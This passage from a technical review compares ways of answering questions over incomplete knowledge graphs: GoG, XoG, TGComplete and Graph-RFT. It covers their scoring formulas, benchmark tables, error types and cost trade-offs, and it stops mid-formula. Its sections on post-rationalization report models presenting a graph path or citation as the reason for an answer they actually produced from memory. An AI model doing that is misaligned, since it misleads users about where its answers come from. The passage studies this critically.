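The published cases look more like recall than inference. When the triple placing the Appalachian Mountains in North America was missing, GoG retrieved several mountains in the range, including Bald Eagle Mountain and Old Rag Mountain. Xu and colleagues write that it could infer the continent from these. But the retrieved triples only link the mountains to the Appalachians and don't give their locations, so the continent must have come from the model's memory. The mountain names may well have helped the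 model recall it.

In that case, the model wrote that the range starts in Alabama and that it starts in North America, and gave both as answers, with Alabama first. The reference answer is North America alone, so a strict reading of Hits@1 would mark the response wrong.

The Guatemala question from the deletion tests leaves more room for inference. GoG retrieved a triple placing Guatemala in North America, and the model wrote that this didn't settle whether the country is in Central America. It then generated four triples, including one placing Central America within North America and another placing Guatemala in Central America. The first makes the second more plausible but doesn't imply it, since Canada is also in North America but not in Central America.

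### What goes wrong

Xu and colleagues sorted GoG's failures into four kinds:

- In a generation error, the model writes a wrong fact. Asked for the mascot of Syracuse University's sports teams, it wrote "Orangemen", which is a name for the teams. The mascot is Otto the Orange.
- In a decomposition error, the model loses track of the question. Asked which Spanish basketball team Pablo Laso coaches, it found Real Madrid Baloncesto at the first search, went on to look up the team's country, and answered "Spain".
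- In a hallucination, as the paper uses the word, the final answer lacks support in the model's notes. Asked when a team led by Larry Baer last won the World Series, the model answered 1 January 2012, which is the date the graph gives for the start of Baer's leadership.
- In a false negative, the answer is right but has a different name from the reference, such as "The US" for "America".

Hallucinations made up most of the errors other than false negatives. An earlier draft of the paper, which used somewhat different categories and deleted one triple per question, attributed about 26% of the errors on CWQ to hallucinations. The three wrong answers above all came from complete graphs, and only the Syracuse one involved a generated triple. Many of GoG's errors therefore come from how the model reads its notes, which better generation would not fix.

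False negatives were more common on damaged graphs, because a model writing from memory may not use the same name as Freebase. As a result, GoG's scores on those graphs and the measured benefit of generation are probably a little too low.

### A generated triple looks like a retrieved one

The main objection to GoG is that it puts generated and retrieved facts into the same notes in the same form. After step 5, the generated triple (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time) looks just like the retrieved triple (Cupertino, adjoin, Palo Alto). Only a full log shows which action produced each triple. El Khatib and Difallah object that the generated facts may be wrong or out of date, and a later audit by Kang and colleagues found that few matched the deleted triples.

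An early mistake can also be followed by true facts from the graph. Suppose the triple for Apple's headquarters is missing and the model writes that Apple is based in New York. GoG then links New York to its Freebase entry and retrieves the city's correct time zone. The answer is wrong for Apple's headquarters, even though it comes from a real triple and only one fact in the chain is false.

GoG's safeguard is the check in step 5, which can catch slips that the model doesn't repeat. In the Cupertino example, two attempts out of three gave Pacific time, so Eastern time stood out. If each attempt is independently right with probability q, the chance that at least two of three are right is

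3q² − 2q³

This is about 0.90 when q is 0.8, but only 0.22 when q is 0.3. GoG has the model choose an answer instead of counting votes, but the same limit probably applies. Repetition helps when the model usually gets a fact right and makes the result worse when it is usually wrong. A model that strongly favors the wrong answer "Orangemen" for Syracuse's mascot will tend to write it every time and then approve it.

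The wording of the check is also weak, because it tells the model to use its own knowledge to select triples relevant to the question but doesn't explicitly ask whether they are true. A triple that wrongly gives Eastern Standard Time is still relevant to a question about time zones. Kang and colleagues describe GoG as never rejecting a candidate, which is hard to reconcile with this step unless they counted only the triples that passed it.

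Some evidence suggests that models are lenient when they judge their own output. In the system that Kang and colleagues built, DeepSeek-V3 proposed missing facts for CWQ questions from passages of text. It judged 33.7% of those facts to be supported by their passages, while Qwen2.5-7B judged 14.1% to be supported. Part of that gap may exist because Qwen is stricter, and Kang and colleagues saw no such leniency when Qwen judged GoG's triples. But even a strict self-check compares a fact from the model's memory with that same memory. If a new person took office after the model's training ended, the model can name the previous holder in every attempt and accept that answer every time.

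## Explore-over-Graph, which predicts the missing facts from the rest of the graph

Explore-over-Graph (XoG), which El Khatib and Difallah published in September 2026, predicts missing facts from patterns in the remaining triples rather than from the language model's memory. If nearly every California town in the graph is on Pacific time, Cupertino probably is too. Researchers call this kind of inference link prediction.

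### Scoring a triple that the graph lacks

A link-prediction model learns a vector, or list of numbers, for every entity and relation in the graph. A scoring function combines the vectors of a head, a relation and a tail into one number, which should be high for true triples and low for false ones. To predict Cupertino's time zone, the model scores (Cupertino, timezone, t) for every entity t and ranks the entities by score.

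XoG uses a scoring function called ComplEx, which comes from Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*. Its vectors contain complex numbers, which have an ordinary "real" part and a part that is a multiple of i, where i² = −1. For vectors with K entries, the score is

φ(h, r, t) = Re(r₁h₁t̄₁ + r₂h₂t̄₂ + … + r_K h_K t̄_K)

To compute the score φ, we first reverse the sign of the imaginary part of each number in the tail's vector (shown by the bar). We then multiply the relation's, head's and tail's numbers at each position, add up the products and keep the real part. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−φ)) turns φ into a probability.

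The sign reversal lets the score depend on the direction of a relation. Suppose each vector has one entry, with Apple = 1, Cupertino = i and headquarters = i. The triple (Apple, headquarters, Cupertino) scores i × 1 × (−i) = 1, which gives a probability of 73%. The reversed triple (Cupertino, headquarters, Apple) is false, and it scores i × i × 1 = −1, or 27%. With only real numbers, both orders would give the same product. A relation that works both ways, such as "spouse", can have a real number as its entry, which gives both directions the same score.

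During training, the program adjusts the numbers until recorded triples score high and false ones score low. Cupertino's vector has to fit its remaining links to California and Palo Alto. Palo Alto's vector has to fit similar links and one to Pacific time, so the two vectors will probably end up similar, and Pacific time will score well for both towns. The result is still only probable. Trouillon and colleagues point out that someone born in Athens, Greece, doesn't necessarily have Greek nationality.

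### EmbedKGQA, the earlier use for questions

*Improving Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Saxena, Tripathi and Talukdar, 2020) introduced EmbedKGQA, the first system to answer multi-hop questions this way. EmbedKGQA turns the whole question into a vector and uses it in place of the relation vector in ComplEx. It then scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer, so it doesn't need an unbroken path from the topic entity to the answer.

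On WebQSP, EmbedKGQA scored 66.6 with the full graph and 53.2 with half of the triples randomly deleted. PullNet, which builds a small graph around each question, fell from 68.1 to 50.1. The difference between the two models was much larger on MetaQA, a set of film questions whose graph has only nine relations. With half the triples deleted, EmbedKGQA scored 91.8 on two-hop questions and PullNet scored 52.1.

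In a stricter test, Saxena and colleagues removed every triple that directly answered a one-hop MetaQA question. EmbedKGQA still got 29.9% right, compared with 20.1% for ComplEx alone, even though ComplEx was given the relation for each question. They attribute the difference to knowledge in the training questions. So even in a small and regular graph, the top prediction for a missing fact was usually wrong. EmbedKGQA needs thousands of training questions and gives no chain of facts to support its answer. XoG needs no training questions and has a language model choose among several predictions at each hop.

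### XoG on the Cupertino question

With Cupertino's time zone missing, XoG would handle the question about Apple's headquarters roughly like this:

1. The language model splits the question in two: where the headquarters is, and which time zone that place is in. It marks both parts as unanswered.
2. For the current entity, XoG lists the relations attached to it in the graph and adds others that are typical of its type.
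3. The language model prunes this list in groups of 30.
4. For each relation that survives, ComplEx ranks the possible entities. If there are many, DistilBERT, a small language model, filters out those that have little to do with the question.
5. The language model selects among the remaining entities, and each one it keeps extends a path.
6. The language model updates the status of the two parts and decides whether it can answer. If it can't, the search continues from the ends of the paths, up to a depth limit.

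The added relations are essential at a gap. Once the triple is gone, "timezone" no longer appears among Cupertino's links, so an agent that chooses only from those links can't pick it. XoG counts how often entities of each type occur with each relation. For an entity e of type t, it ranks relation r by

ψ(r | e) = F[t, r] / Σ_k F[t, k]

where F[t, r] is the count for that type and relation, and the sum runs over all relations. With invented numbers, suppose that places have 1,000 links in total, of which 300 are "located in", 200 are "timezone" and 5 are "sister city". "Timezone" then scores 0.2 for Cupertino, even though Cupertino itself has no such link.

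Wikidata includes the type of many entities directly. For Freebase, XoG infers an entity's type from the names of its relations. For example, an entity with a relation called "film.film.directed_by" counts as a film.

El Khatib and Difallah tested the first choice of relation on its own, using WebQSP. When the language model saw only the relations attached to the topic entity, it kept the right one for 80.2% of questions with the complete graph, 35.0% at 40% deletion and 10.5% at 80%. With XoG's longer list, the rate stayed between 77% and 78% throughout. When the model had to choose from every relation in the graph, it kept the right one for only 6.2% of questions.

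XoG's list has about 98 relations on average, enough to fill four groups, and XoG assigns relations to the groups at random. The model can keep several relations from each group, then chooses among the ones it kept in a final round. Compared with showing the model the whole list at once, grouping raised the success rate from 77.4% to 80.4% on the complete graph, and by about the same amount on damaged graphs.

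### Scores at 40% deletion

The next table gives XoG's Hits@1 scores with six backbones. The "gain" columns show XoG's score at 40% deletion minus the same backbone's score without a graph.

| Backbone | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, 40% deleted | Gain | CWQ, complete | CWQ, 40% deleted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 77.6 | 1.6 | 64.4 | 55.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.9 | 71.8 | 9.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 5.0 |
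| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.9 | 81.6 | 4.7 | 66.1 | 61.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 83.5 | 7.1 | 72.0 | 64.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 4.7 | 80.5 | 75.9 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 4.7 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 6.0 |

With GPT-3.5 at 40% deletion, XoG beat GoG by 11 points on both WebQSP and CWQ. Most of that lead may not come from the method. El Khatib and Difallah took GoG's scores from Xu and colleagues, whose scores for GPT-3.5 without a graph were 14 to 15 points lower than El Khatib and Difallah's own. The GPT-4 comparison is more reliable because the two papers' no-graph scores agree to within a point. In that comparison, XoG led by 3.2 points on WebQSP and 4.3 on CWQ.

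They ran PoG themselves on the damaged graphs. With GPT-3.5 and the complete graph, XoG led PoG by less than two points on both WebQSP and CWQ. At 40% deletion, the lead grew to 7.9 points on WebQSP but only to 2.0 on CWQ.

With the newest models, XoG's lead over ToG shows a similar split between the two sets. On WebQSP, the lead grew from 1.1 points on the complete graph to 5.2 at 40% deletion with GPT-5.5, and from 3.4 to 6.8 with Opus 4.8. On CWQ, it shrank from 2.5 to 1.8 with GPT-5.5 and from 5.0 to 0.6 with Opus. If XoG were recovering many missing facts on CWQ, its lead should have grown there too. Link prediction seems to help most when a question needs a single fact. On a longer path, a wrong prediction at the first hop makes the next prediction start from the wrong entity.

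### Is it better than memory alone?

El Khatib and Difallah write that the models score well below XoG when they have no graph, even when XoG is tested at 40% deletion. They conclude that XoG's gains don't come mainly from memorised Freebase facts.

The scores only partly support the first claim. With GPT-3.5, the paper's default model, the margin is 1.6 points on both sets, which is too small to distinguish from chance with about 1,000 questions. The 1.9-point margin for GPT-5.5 on CWQ is similarly weak evidence. The margins for GPT-4 and for Qwen3 on WebQSP are much clearer, and all twelve margins are positive, averaging about five points. XoG therefore probably improves on memory at this deletion rate, but how much depends on the backbone.

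At 80% deletion, however, XoG with GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-3.5 without a graph, scoring 72.3 against 76.0 on WebQSP and 48.7 against 54.1 on CWQ. If XoG's scores fall linearly between 40% and 80% deletion, the two break even at about 52% deletion on WebQSP and 49% on CWQ. The paper reports no scores at 80% deletion for the stronger backbones.

Even a large margin wouldn't establish the second claim, about memorised facts. XoG gives the language model readable names, so link prediction turns an open question into a multiple-choice one. A model that can't produce a memorised fact unprompted may still pick it from a list. In the paper's example, the question is who is married to the Prince of Wales. ComplEx proposes several people, and the language model picks Catherine. If the marriage triple were missing, the graph might still connect her to him through their children, but a language model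 would hardly need that connection to answer. XoG also gives some answers without any supporting chain, and the paper classes these as answers from memory.

### What link prediction contributes

An ablation with GPT-3.5 on WebQSP shows how much each part matters.

| Version of XoG | Complete | 40% deleted | 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.7 | 77.6 | 72.3 |
| No added relations | 82.9 | 73.8 | 68.9 |
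| No link prediction | 76.2 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| ComplEx's top entity, no choice by the language model | 77.9 | 69.8 | 65.7 |
| ComplEx's top three, no choice by the language model | 78.6 | 73.2 | 66.9 |
| DistilBERT chooses the relations | 78.2 | 74.6 | 70.7 |

Without link prediction, the score at 40% deletion drops by 15.6 points to 62.0, which is 14 points below GPT-3.5's score with no graph. So searching a damaged graph without link prediction does a lot of harm, and most of the gain from link prediction comes from undoing that harm.

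Link prediction also adds 7.5 points on the complete graph, where no needed fact is missing. El Khatib and Difallah suggest that the ranking helps to choose among many real neighbours, such as an actor's co-stars. This may also explain some of the 15.6-point improvement at 40% deletion, so we can't credit all of it to recovered facts.

Surprisingly, the version without link prediction does better at 80% deletion than at 40%. The paper attributes this to which triples happen to be missing and which other paths remain. Another possibility is that the search finds nothing more often at 80%, and the language model then answers from memory, which is right about three quarters of the time on this set. At 40%, the search may more often find a path that looks relevant but leads to a wrong answer. Knowing how often this version answers from memory would settle the question, but the paper reports that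 figure only for the full system and for PoG.

Letting the language model choose entities from ComplEx's suggestions, instead of taking the first one, adds 7.8 points at 40% deletion. This helps because the right answer is often well down the list. Given the correct relation, ComplEx ranked the answer second on average with the complete graph, 15th at 40% deletion and 51st at 80%. A longer list is more likely to include the answer but also gives the language model more wrong names to choose from.

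### Cost

XoG needs less computation than PoG, particularly on incomplete graphs, where PoG keeps going back to look for other paths. At 40% deletion on WebQSP, XoG used about 5,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question, 33% fewer than PoG's roughly 8,400. On CWQ, the reduction was 22%, with 14 calls to the language model instead of nearly 18. On complete graphs, XoG made only 2% to 7% fewer calls.

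XoG takes about 12 seconds to answer a question, of which ComplEx scoring takes only 0.3 seconds. Training the vectors on Freebase takes about five hours on one high-end graphics processor, and an entity added to the graph later has no vector until the next training run. The competing method that needs the least computation is a single prompt to the language model alone. With GPT-3.5 on CWQ, XoG made 14 calls per question and scored 1.6 points higher than that prompt, though the gain is uncertain.

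### Results on BRINK

El Khatib and Difallah also tested XoG on the Wikidata part of BRINK, which removes only facts that other facts imply. With GPT-3.5, XoG's F1 fell from 0.71 on the complete graph to 0.52 on the incomplete one. PoG and StructGPT, which also had no question training, fell much further, from 0.71 to 0.34 and from 0.81 to 0.40. RoG and GNN-RAG, which were trained on BRINK questions, scored higher than XoG on the incomplete graph, between 0.62 and 0.68.

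BRINK suits link prediction well because the rules behind its questions are regular patterns in the graph, and ComplEx learns from the same kind of pattern. For example, if "spouse" nearly always holds in both directions, training will push the vectors to reflect that.

This test doesn't rule out memory either, because it used readable names instead of the random numbers that Zhou and colleagues normally use. It would be interesting to run XoG with numbers. ComplEx doesn't use names, so it would rank the entities exactly as before, and any drop in the score would come from the language model.

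### Where the predictions fail

Most of XoG's errors are what the paper calls retrieval gaps, where the right answer appears nowhere in the retrieved chains. On WebQSP, retrieval gaps made up 84% of errors with the complete graph, 90% at 40% deletion and 93% at 80%. The shares for CWQ were almost the same. At 80% deletion on CWQ, XoG failed to retrieve the right answer for nearly half of all questions, and it picked a wrong answer from a chain that contained the right one for only about 3%.

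El Khatib and Difallah attribute the growing losses mainly to the quality of the vectors. That probably explains the increase, but retrieval gaps are already the main problem on the complete graph, and a wrong relation causes them just as a bad ranking does. In the separate test, XoG missed the right first relation for about a fifth of the questions.

A better predictor should help. *Joint Knowledge Base Completion and Question Answering by Combining Large Language Models* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several on parts of Wikidata with 50% or 70% of the training triples deleted. ComplEx ranked the right entity first for 7% to 13% of the test triples, while KGT5, which treats each triple as text, did so for 47% to 51%. The paper's own system, JCQL, includes an agent that can call a text-based predictor of this kind, search the graph, or generate triples from memory. XoG could use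 such a predictor too, but a predictor that reads names can draw on whatever it has learned about them from other text, which would make it even harder to tell what came from the graph.

The deletion tests also make link prediction easier than it would be on a really incomplete graph. At 40% deletion, the average WebQSP question loses 13.9 edges. Over 1,000 questions, that adds up to at most about 14,000 triples, or roughly 0.01% of the 126 million in Freebase. The type counts hardly change, and ComplEx can learn from an almost intact graph. Real gaps occur everywhere, including in the triples that a prediction would rely on. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ComplEx's success rate on the WebQSP graph fell from 12.7% to 8.5% when it could learn from only 30% of the training triples instead of 50%.

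XoG needs an entity's type to propose typical relations, so it doesn't suit graphs that lack usable types. Even with types, it may miss a relation that editors have rarely recorded for a whole class of entities. For example, if hardly any minor politicians in a graph have a recorded spouse, "spouse" will rank low for all of them.

If XoG queries ComplEx for the spouse of an unmarried politician, ComplEx still returns a ranked list of people, because it ranks candidates even when none is correct. Unless the language model rejects every name, a predicted marriage becomes part of the chain that supports the answer. The paper describes such answers as grounded in the graph, but nobody recorded that marriage, so readers have no source to check.

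## TGComplete, which looks for the missing facts in text and declines the unsupported ones

TGComplete, a system that Kang and colleagues published in June 2026, fills a gap in the graph only when it judges that a passage of text supports the missing fact. Otherwise, it leaves the gap open. The aim is to give each added fact provenance, a recorded source that a reader can look up. Facts that GoG recalls from memory or XoG predicts have no such source.

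### One gap, step by step

Suppose the graph lacks the triple for Apple's headquarters. TGComplete explores the graph much as ToG does until it reaches the gap (Apple, headquarters, ?). It then does the following:

1. It searches a collection of Wikipedia articles for the entity and the relation, and takes the five best passages. If the collection doesn't cover the entity, it looks on live Wikipedia.
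2. The language model picks out possible answers from each passage, and TGComplete keeps the one that appears in the most articles.
3. It rejects this candidate if it conflicts with a fact in the graph.
4. Otherwise it scores the candidate and admits it at 0.5 or above.
5. If the candidate fails, TGComplete searches again with a more specific query, up to two more times. It never lowers the threshold.

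The score is

score = 0.35 · min(1, n/n₀) + 0.65 · e

Here n is the number of different articles with a passage that mentions both entities, and n₀ is the number at which the agreement score reaches its maximum. The language model classifies whether the passages entail the fact, meaning that they state or clearly imply it, and e is 1 for entailed, 0.6 for uncertain and 0 for not entailed. The paper gives no value for n₀, so the examples here use 3.

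If the articles on Apple and Cupertino both say that Apple's headquarters are in Cupertino, the score is 0.35 × 2/3 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.88, so TGComplete accepts Cupertino and records the two passages.

If the time zone is missing too, the next gap is (Cupertino, timezone, ?). The only useful passage may be about a product launch in Cupertino at 10 a.m. Pacific Standard Time. If the model classifies this passage as insufficient to establish the town's time zone, the score is 0.35 × 1/3 + 0 = 0.12, and TGComplete declines the fact even though it is true.

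### A lenient check

With these weights, the model's verdict almost entirely determines whether a fact passes. An entailed fact scores at least 0.65 and always passes, while one that isn't entailed scores at most 0.35 and always fails. An uncertain fact starts at 0.39 and needs another 0.11 to pass, which it gets once n/n₀ reaches about 0.31. If n₀ is 3 or less, a single article that mentions both entities is enough. If the model had been unsure about the product launch, Pacific Standard Time would have scored 0.51 and passed.

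The facts that TGComplete admitted suggest that its check is lenient. Kang and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, then had DeepSeek-V3 recheck the admitted facts under a stricter rule, which required a passage to clearly support the fact and not merely mention both entities. At 40% deletion, only 16.8% of TGComplete's admitted facts on CWQ and 11.7% on WebQSP met this standard, compared with 2.3% and 3.5% for GoG. TGComplete's prompt doesn't stop the model from using its own knowledge, so Qwen may have approved some facts based on its training rather than the text.

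The conflict check probably has little effect. It covers a short list of relations that should have only one value, such as place of birth, and rejects a candidate if the graph already records a different value. But the paper defines a gap as an entity and relation for which the graph has no triple, so there should rarely be anything to conflict with. The list also includes "spouse", so the check could reject a true second marriage because the graph records the first. In a test on 150 questions, removing this check or any other part of the scoring did not significantly change exact match.

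### True facts that no passage supports

Because the researchers know which triples they deleted, they can test the added facts as well as the final answers. Kang and colleagues labelled each fact for correctness and support. A fact is correct if it matches a deleted triple or one still in the graph, and supported if a passage entails it. The table shows the results for facts that GoG generated on CWQ at 40% deletion, using passages of up to 50 words.

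| GoG's generated facts | A passage supports it | No passage supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4% | 96% |
| Not correct | 4% | 96% |

The two rows are identical, so for these facts, finding a supporting passage gave no information about whether a fact was correct.

To check whether their earlier search had missed support, the researchers then searched the full text of all 6,040 articles in the collection. DeepSeek-V3 judged every article that mentioned both entities in a fact. Depending on the question set and deletion rate, 90% to 96% of GoG's correct facts still had no support, as did 76% to 92% of TGComplete's, even though TGComplete takes its candidates from passages. Many of the extra matches were accidental. For the fact that people speak English in Cyprus, the two names appeared together only because of a mention of "James II of Cyprus".

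The gap arose partly because Freebase stores many facts in a form that prose rarely uses, such as links through unnamed nodes. But the gap was also large for everyday facts (88% to 92%) and for facts about obscure entities (81% to 93%).

The search required a single article to support the whole fact, so it couldn't combine one article that places Cupertino in California with another that puts California on Pacific time. The collection covered only the questions' topic entities and the entities on their reasoning paths. It also left out the tables of facts that accompany many articles, which is where Wikipedia usually gives a town's time zone.

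A search of the open web can support many more facts. In *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1 write 100 million triples from memory and checked a sample of 1,000 by web search. They judged 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports a precision above 90% for a similar collection of 38 million triples. These models weren't asked for particular facts and probably wrote more of those that are common in text, whereas GoG has to supply whichever fact is missing. Still, the 76% to 96% figure is best read as the share of correct facts that one small part of Wikipedia can't confirm, and a wider search might well confirm many of them.

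### Compared with GoG

These are the results at 40% deletion, with the same backbone and the same 300 questions from each set.

| | GoG, CWQ | TGComplete, CWQ | GoG, WebQSP | TGComplete, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 39.3 | 38.3 | 64.0 | 68.3 |
| Facts added | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Added facts that match a deleted triple | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Declined facts that were correct | – | 24.4% | – | 50.2% |

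The exact-match scores show no detectable difference between TGComplete and GoG. On CWQ, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.7 points in GoG's favour to 3.3 in TGComplete's, so either system could be ahead by a few points. TGComplete's lead on WebQSP is close to significant (p = 0.085).

TGComplete's added facts were more precise than GoG's. On CWQ, about 24 of its 158 facts matched a deleted triple, compared with 13 of GoG's 507. GoG's other 494 facts are not necessarily false, because a true fact fails this test if its wording differs from Freebase's or if it was not among the deleted triples.

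The last two rows of the table show that on WebQSP, half of the facts TGComplete declined were correct, but only about a fifth of those it admitted were. The two rows probably use different standards, since the label for declined facts also seems to count triples that are still in the graph. Scoring the admitted facts by the looser standard would show whether the system keeps the right candidates, but the paper doesn't report that score.

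It is also unclear whether the higher precision comes from the check or from the search for passages. Kang and colleagues credit the check. In a control experiment, they applied it to facts generated by GoG, and it rejected 453 of 507 on CWQ and 285 of 370 on WebQSP. Of the facts that passed, 83% on CWQ and 88% on WebQSP had no supporting passage, compared with 35% and 47% of the facts that TGComplete admitted. So the search makes admitted facts much more likely to have a supporting passage, because a candidate taken from a passage already has some textual support. Kang and colleagues don't report how many of the filtered GoG facts were correct. Since supporting passages were equally common for GoG's correct and incorrect facts, the check may have done little to separate them.

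### Where the correct answers came from

Rejecting nearly 90% of GoG's generated facts on CWQ lowered its exact match by only 0.7 points, so few of those facts can have affected the answers. To find out what did, Kang and colleagues checked the saved logs of each correctly answered question to see whether a path led from the question to the answer through real triples alone, only with an unsupported added fact, or not at all.

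| System and questions | Correct answers | Through real triples | Only with an unsupported fact | No path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoG, CWQ | 118 | 66.1% | 3.4% | 30.5% |
| GoG, WebQSP | 192 | 80.7% | 4.7% | 14.6% |
| TGComplete, CWQ | 115 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 29.6% |
| TGComplete, WebQSP | 205 | 79.5% | 8.8% | 11.7% |

About 95% to 97% of GoG's correct answers therefore didn't depend on an unsupported fact. The paper gives this range as a general finding, but the share is 91.2% for TGComplete on WebQSP.

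The categories don't include answers that depended on a supported fact, yet each row adds up to 100%. Either the facts that TGComplete found in text were not essential to any correct answer, or the paper counted those answers in another category. In the first case, the supported facts that TGComplete added did not contribute to its exact match score.

The answers with no path came from the language model's memory, usually after the agent had run out of useful steps. GoG gave 36 such answers on CWQ, or 12% of the 300 questions. The same model answers 13% correctly without retrieval, so it may have been able to answer most of these questions from the start.

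Memory's real share may be larger than 30.5%, because the model may not have used every path in the log. Paths lead to well-connected entities such as the United States from almost anywhere in the graph, often through links unrelated to the question. Removing part of the graph and rerunning the system is a more direct test. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes entities, triples and parts of paths to find which change the output most. Kang and colleagues chose not to rerun the models, because the outputs might have varied for other reasons.

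Agents also bypass the graph when it is complete. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) scored each answer 1 if it came entirely from the graph, 0.5 if it combined the graph with the model's own knowledge, and 0 if it came from memory alone. With GPT-4.1-mini on CWQ, ToG averaged 0.303 and PoG 0.371 over all answers, right and wrong. Since every answer that used the graph scored at least 0.5, at most 61% of ToG's answers used it, and at least 39% came from memory alone. For PoG, at least 26% came from memory alone.

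In one example from the CCoR paper, the question is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. ToG and PoG called the model 32 and 30 times, then answered "University of Washington" from the model's memory. CCoR found eight teams that Robinson had played for, then queried the graph for the one with that song. It gave the reference answer, "Washington Huskies football", in six calls. CCoR's average score on CWQ was 0.691. Its method needs the song to be in the graph, so on an incomplete graph it would sometimes answer from memory too.

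### Showing the path as the reason

Many of these systems present a path, such as Apple to Cupertino to Pacific Standard Time, as the reason for their answer. Every step may be true even if the model produced the answer from memory without using the path. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes this distinction for citations, calling a citation correct if the source supports the statement and faithful if the model actually used the source. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model produces an answer first and then looks for a source to attach.

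Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often this happens with Qwen2.5-7B, the model TGComplete used. They gave the model five passages and had it cite one for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words from a sentence into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

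The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The true rate of unfaithful citations could be higher, since a citation that doesn't move may still point to a source the model didn't use.

For 30.5% of GoG's correct CWQ answers, no chain of facts in the log leads to them, so any path the system displays can't be the reason for the answer.

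Recording sources for individual facts did not make the answers noticeably easier to check. Kang and colleagues gave two people 120 answers without saying which system had produced them. The two could verify 6.7% of TGComplete's answers and 5.0% of GoG's. In an earlier user study, Raman and colleagues found that plausible explanations of the models' predictions were hard to get even from unaltered graphs.

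TGComplete is also stricter about intermediate facts than about final answers. It can decline to add Cupertino's time zone because it has no source, then answer "Pacific Standard Time" from memory. Nearly 30% of its correct CWQ answers were of this kind. An easy improvement would be to tell the user where each answer came from. CCoR already logs when it falls back on the model's knowledge, so it could report this alongside the path.

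### Is it worth declining?

A system that relies only on the graph and the retrieved text can't avoid every error. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove this by comparing two possible worlds with identical evidence. If a language model proposes a name for the minor politician's unrecorded spouse, the evidence is the same whether or not the two are married. Any fixed rule, however well it searches that evidence, must therefore make the same decision in both worlds and be wrong in one of them.

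Li and Song therefore separate facts that the evidence contradicts from facts that it merely doesn't support. For the second kind, they recommend searching again, checking another source or abstaining. They also describe a softer option, which is to keep an unsupported answer as a possibility but give it less weight:

new weight ∝ p · e^(−λE)

Here p is the probability the language model gives to a chain of reasoning, E measures how poorly the evidence supports it, and λ sets how much the evidence counts. Suppose the model gives 0.8 to an unsupported chain with E = 1 and 0.2 to a supported one with E = 0. With λ = 2, the weights become about 0.35 and 0.65, so the supported chain ranks first but the unsupported one stays available for further checks. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this on real questions.

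To estimate how many correct answers TGComplete misses by declining facts, Kang and colleagues put all the declined facts back into the logs. The right answer became reachable for only 2.7% of the wrongly answered questions on CWQ and 5.3% on WebQSP, or about five questions in each set. These figures may be too low, because the logs don't record where the search would have gone next. If TGComplete had declined Cupertino as Apple's headquarters, it might never have looked up the town's time zone, and restoring the headquarters triple afterwards wouldn't add the time zone. But GoG, which fills gaps freely, had no detectable advantage in exact match, so TGComplete probably misses few answers by declining facts. TGComplete takes about 1.6 times as long per question as GoG.

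Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how likely a candidate is to be right and how much harm a wrong one does. If a candidate is right with probability p, a right one brings benefit B and a wrong one does harm H, then declining is better when

H/B > p/(1 − p)

TGComplete's strict precision on CWQ is 0.152. At that precision, adding a fact without further checks is worthwhile only if a wrong fact does less than about 0.18 times as much harm as a right one does good. In the GPT-4.1 sample, where the share of true facts is 0.755, this threshold is about 3. There is therefore less reason to decline facts from a more knowledgeable model, though Kang and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3.

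If the system uses an added fact for one answer and then discards it, both B and H are small because few answers depend on added facts. The case for declining is much stronger when the system saves the fact to a shared graph, where a false fact about a marriage or headquarters could affect the answer to every later question that uses it.

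## Graph-RFT, which trains a model to recognise when the graph is not enough

When a graph search doesn't find a needed fact, a system can answer from the triples it has found, search another source, answer from the language model's memory, or decline to answer. GoG, XoG and TGComplete each have one main remedy for a gap. *Plan Then Retrieve* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents Graph-RFT, which trains a model to choose between the graph and the web as it works.

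### What each option is worth

The comparison of benefit and harm used for TGComplete also works here, once we subtract the cost c of each option. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses H, an option that is right with probability p has an expected value of

p − (1 − p)H − c

Suppose a search to answer the question about Apple's time zone has reached Cupertino but found no time zone there. The probabilities and costs below are invented.

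| Option | Chance of being right | Cost | Value if H = 1 | Value if H = 4 | Value if H = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the triples found | 0.30 | 0 | −0.40 | −2.50 | −6.00 |
| Answer from memory | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Search the web | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.60 |
| Decline | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The web is the best choice when a wrong answer costs 1 or 4 points, and declining is best when it costs 9. A web search is worth more than memory only if

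(p_web − p_memory)(1 + H) > c

If answers from memory were right 95% of the time and answers from the web 97%, the gain from searching at H = 1 would be 0.04, less than the 0.10 penalty for the search.

In practice, a system has to estimate these probabilities, which depend partly on why the search found nothing. If a share m of the needed facts is missing, and the search overlooks a share f of those that are present, the chance that an unfound fact is really missing is

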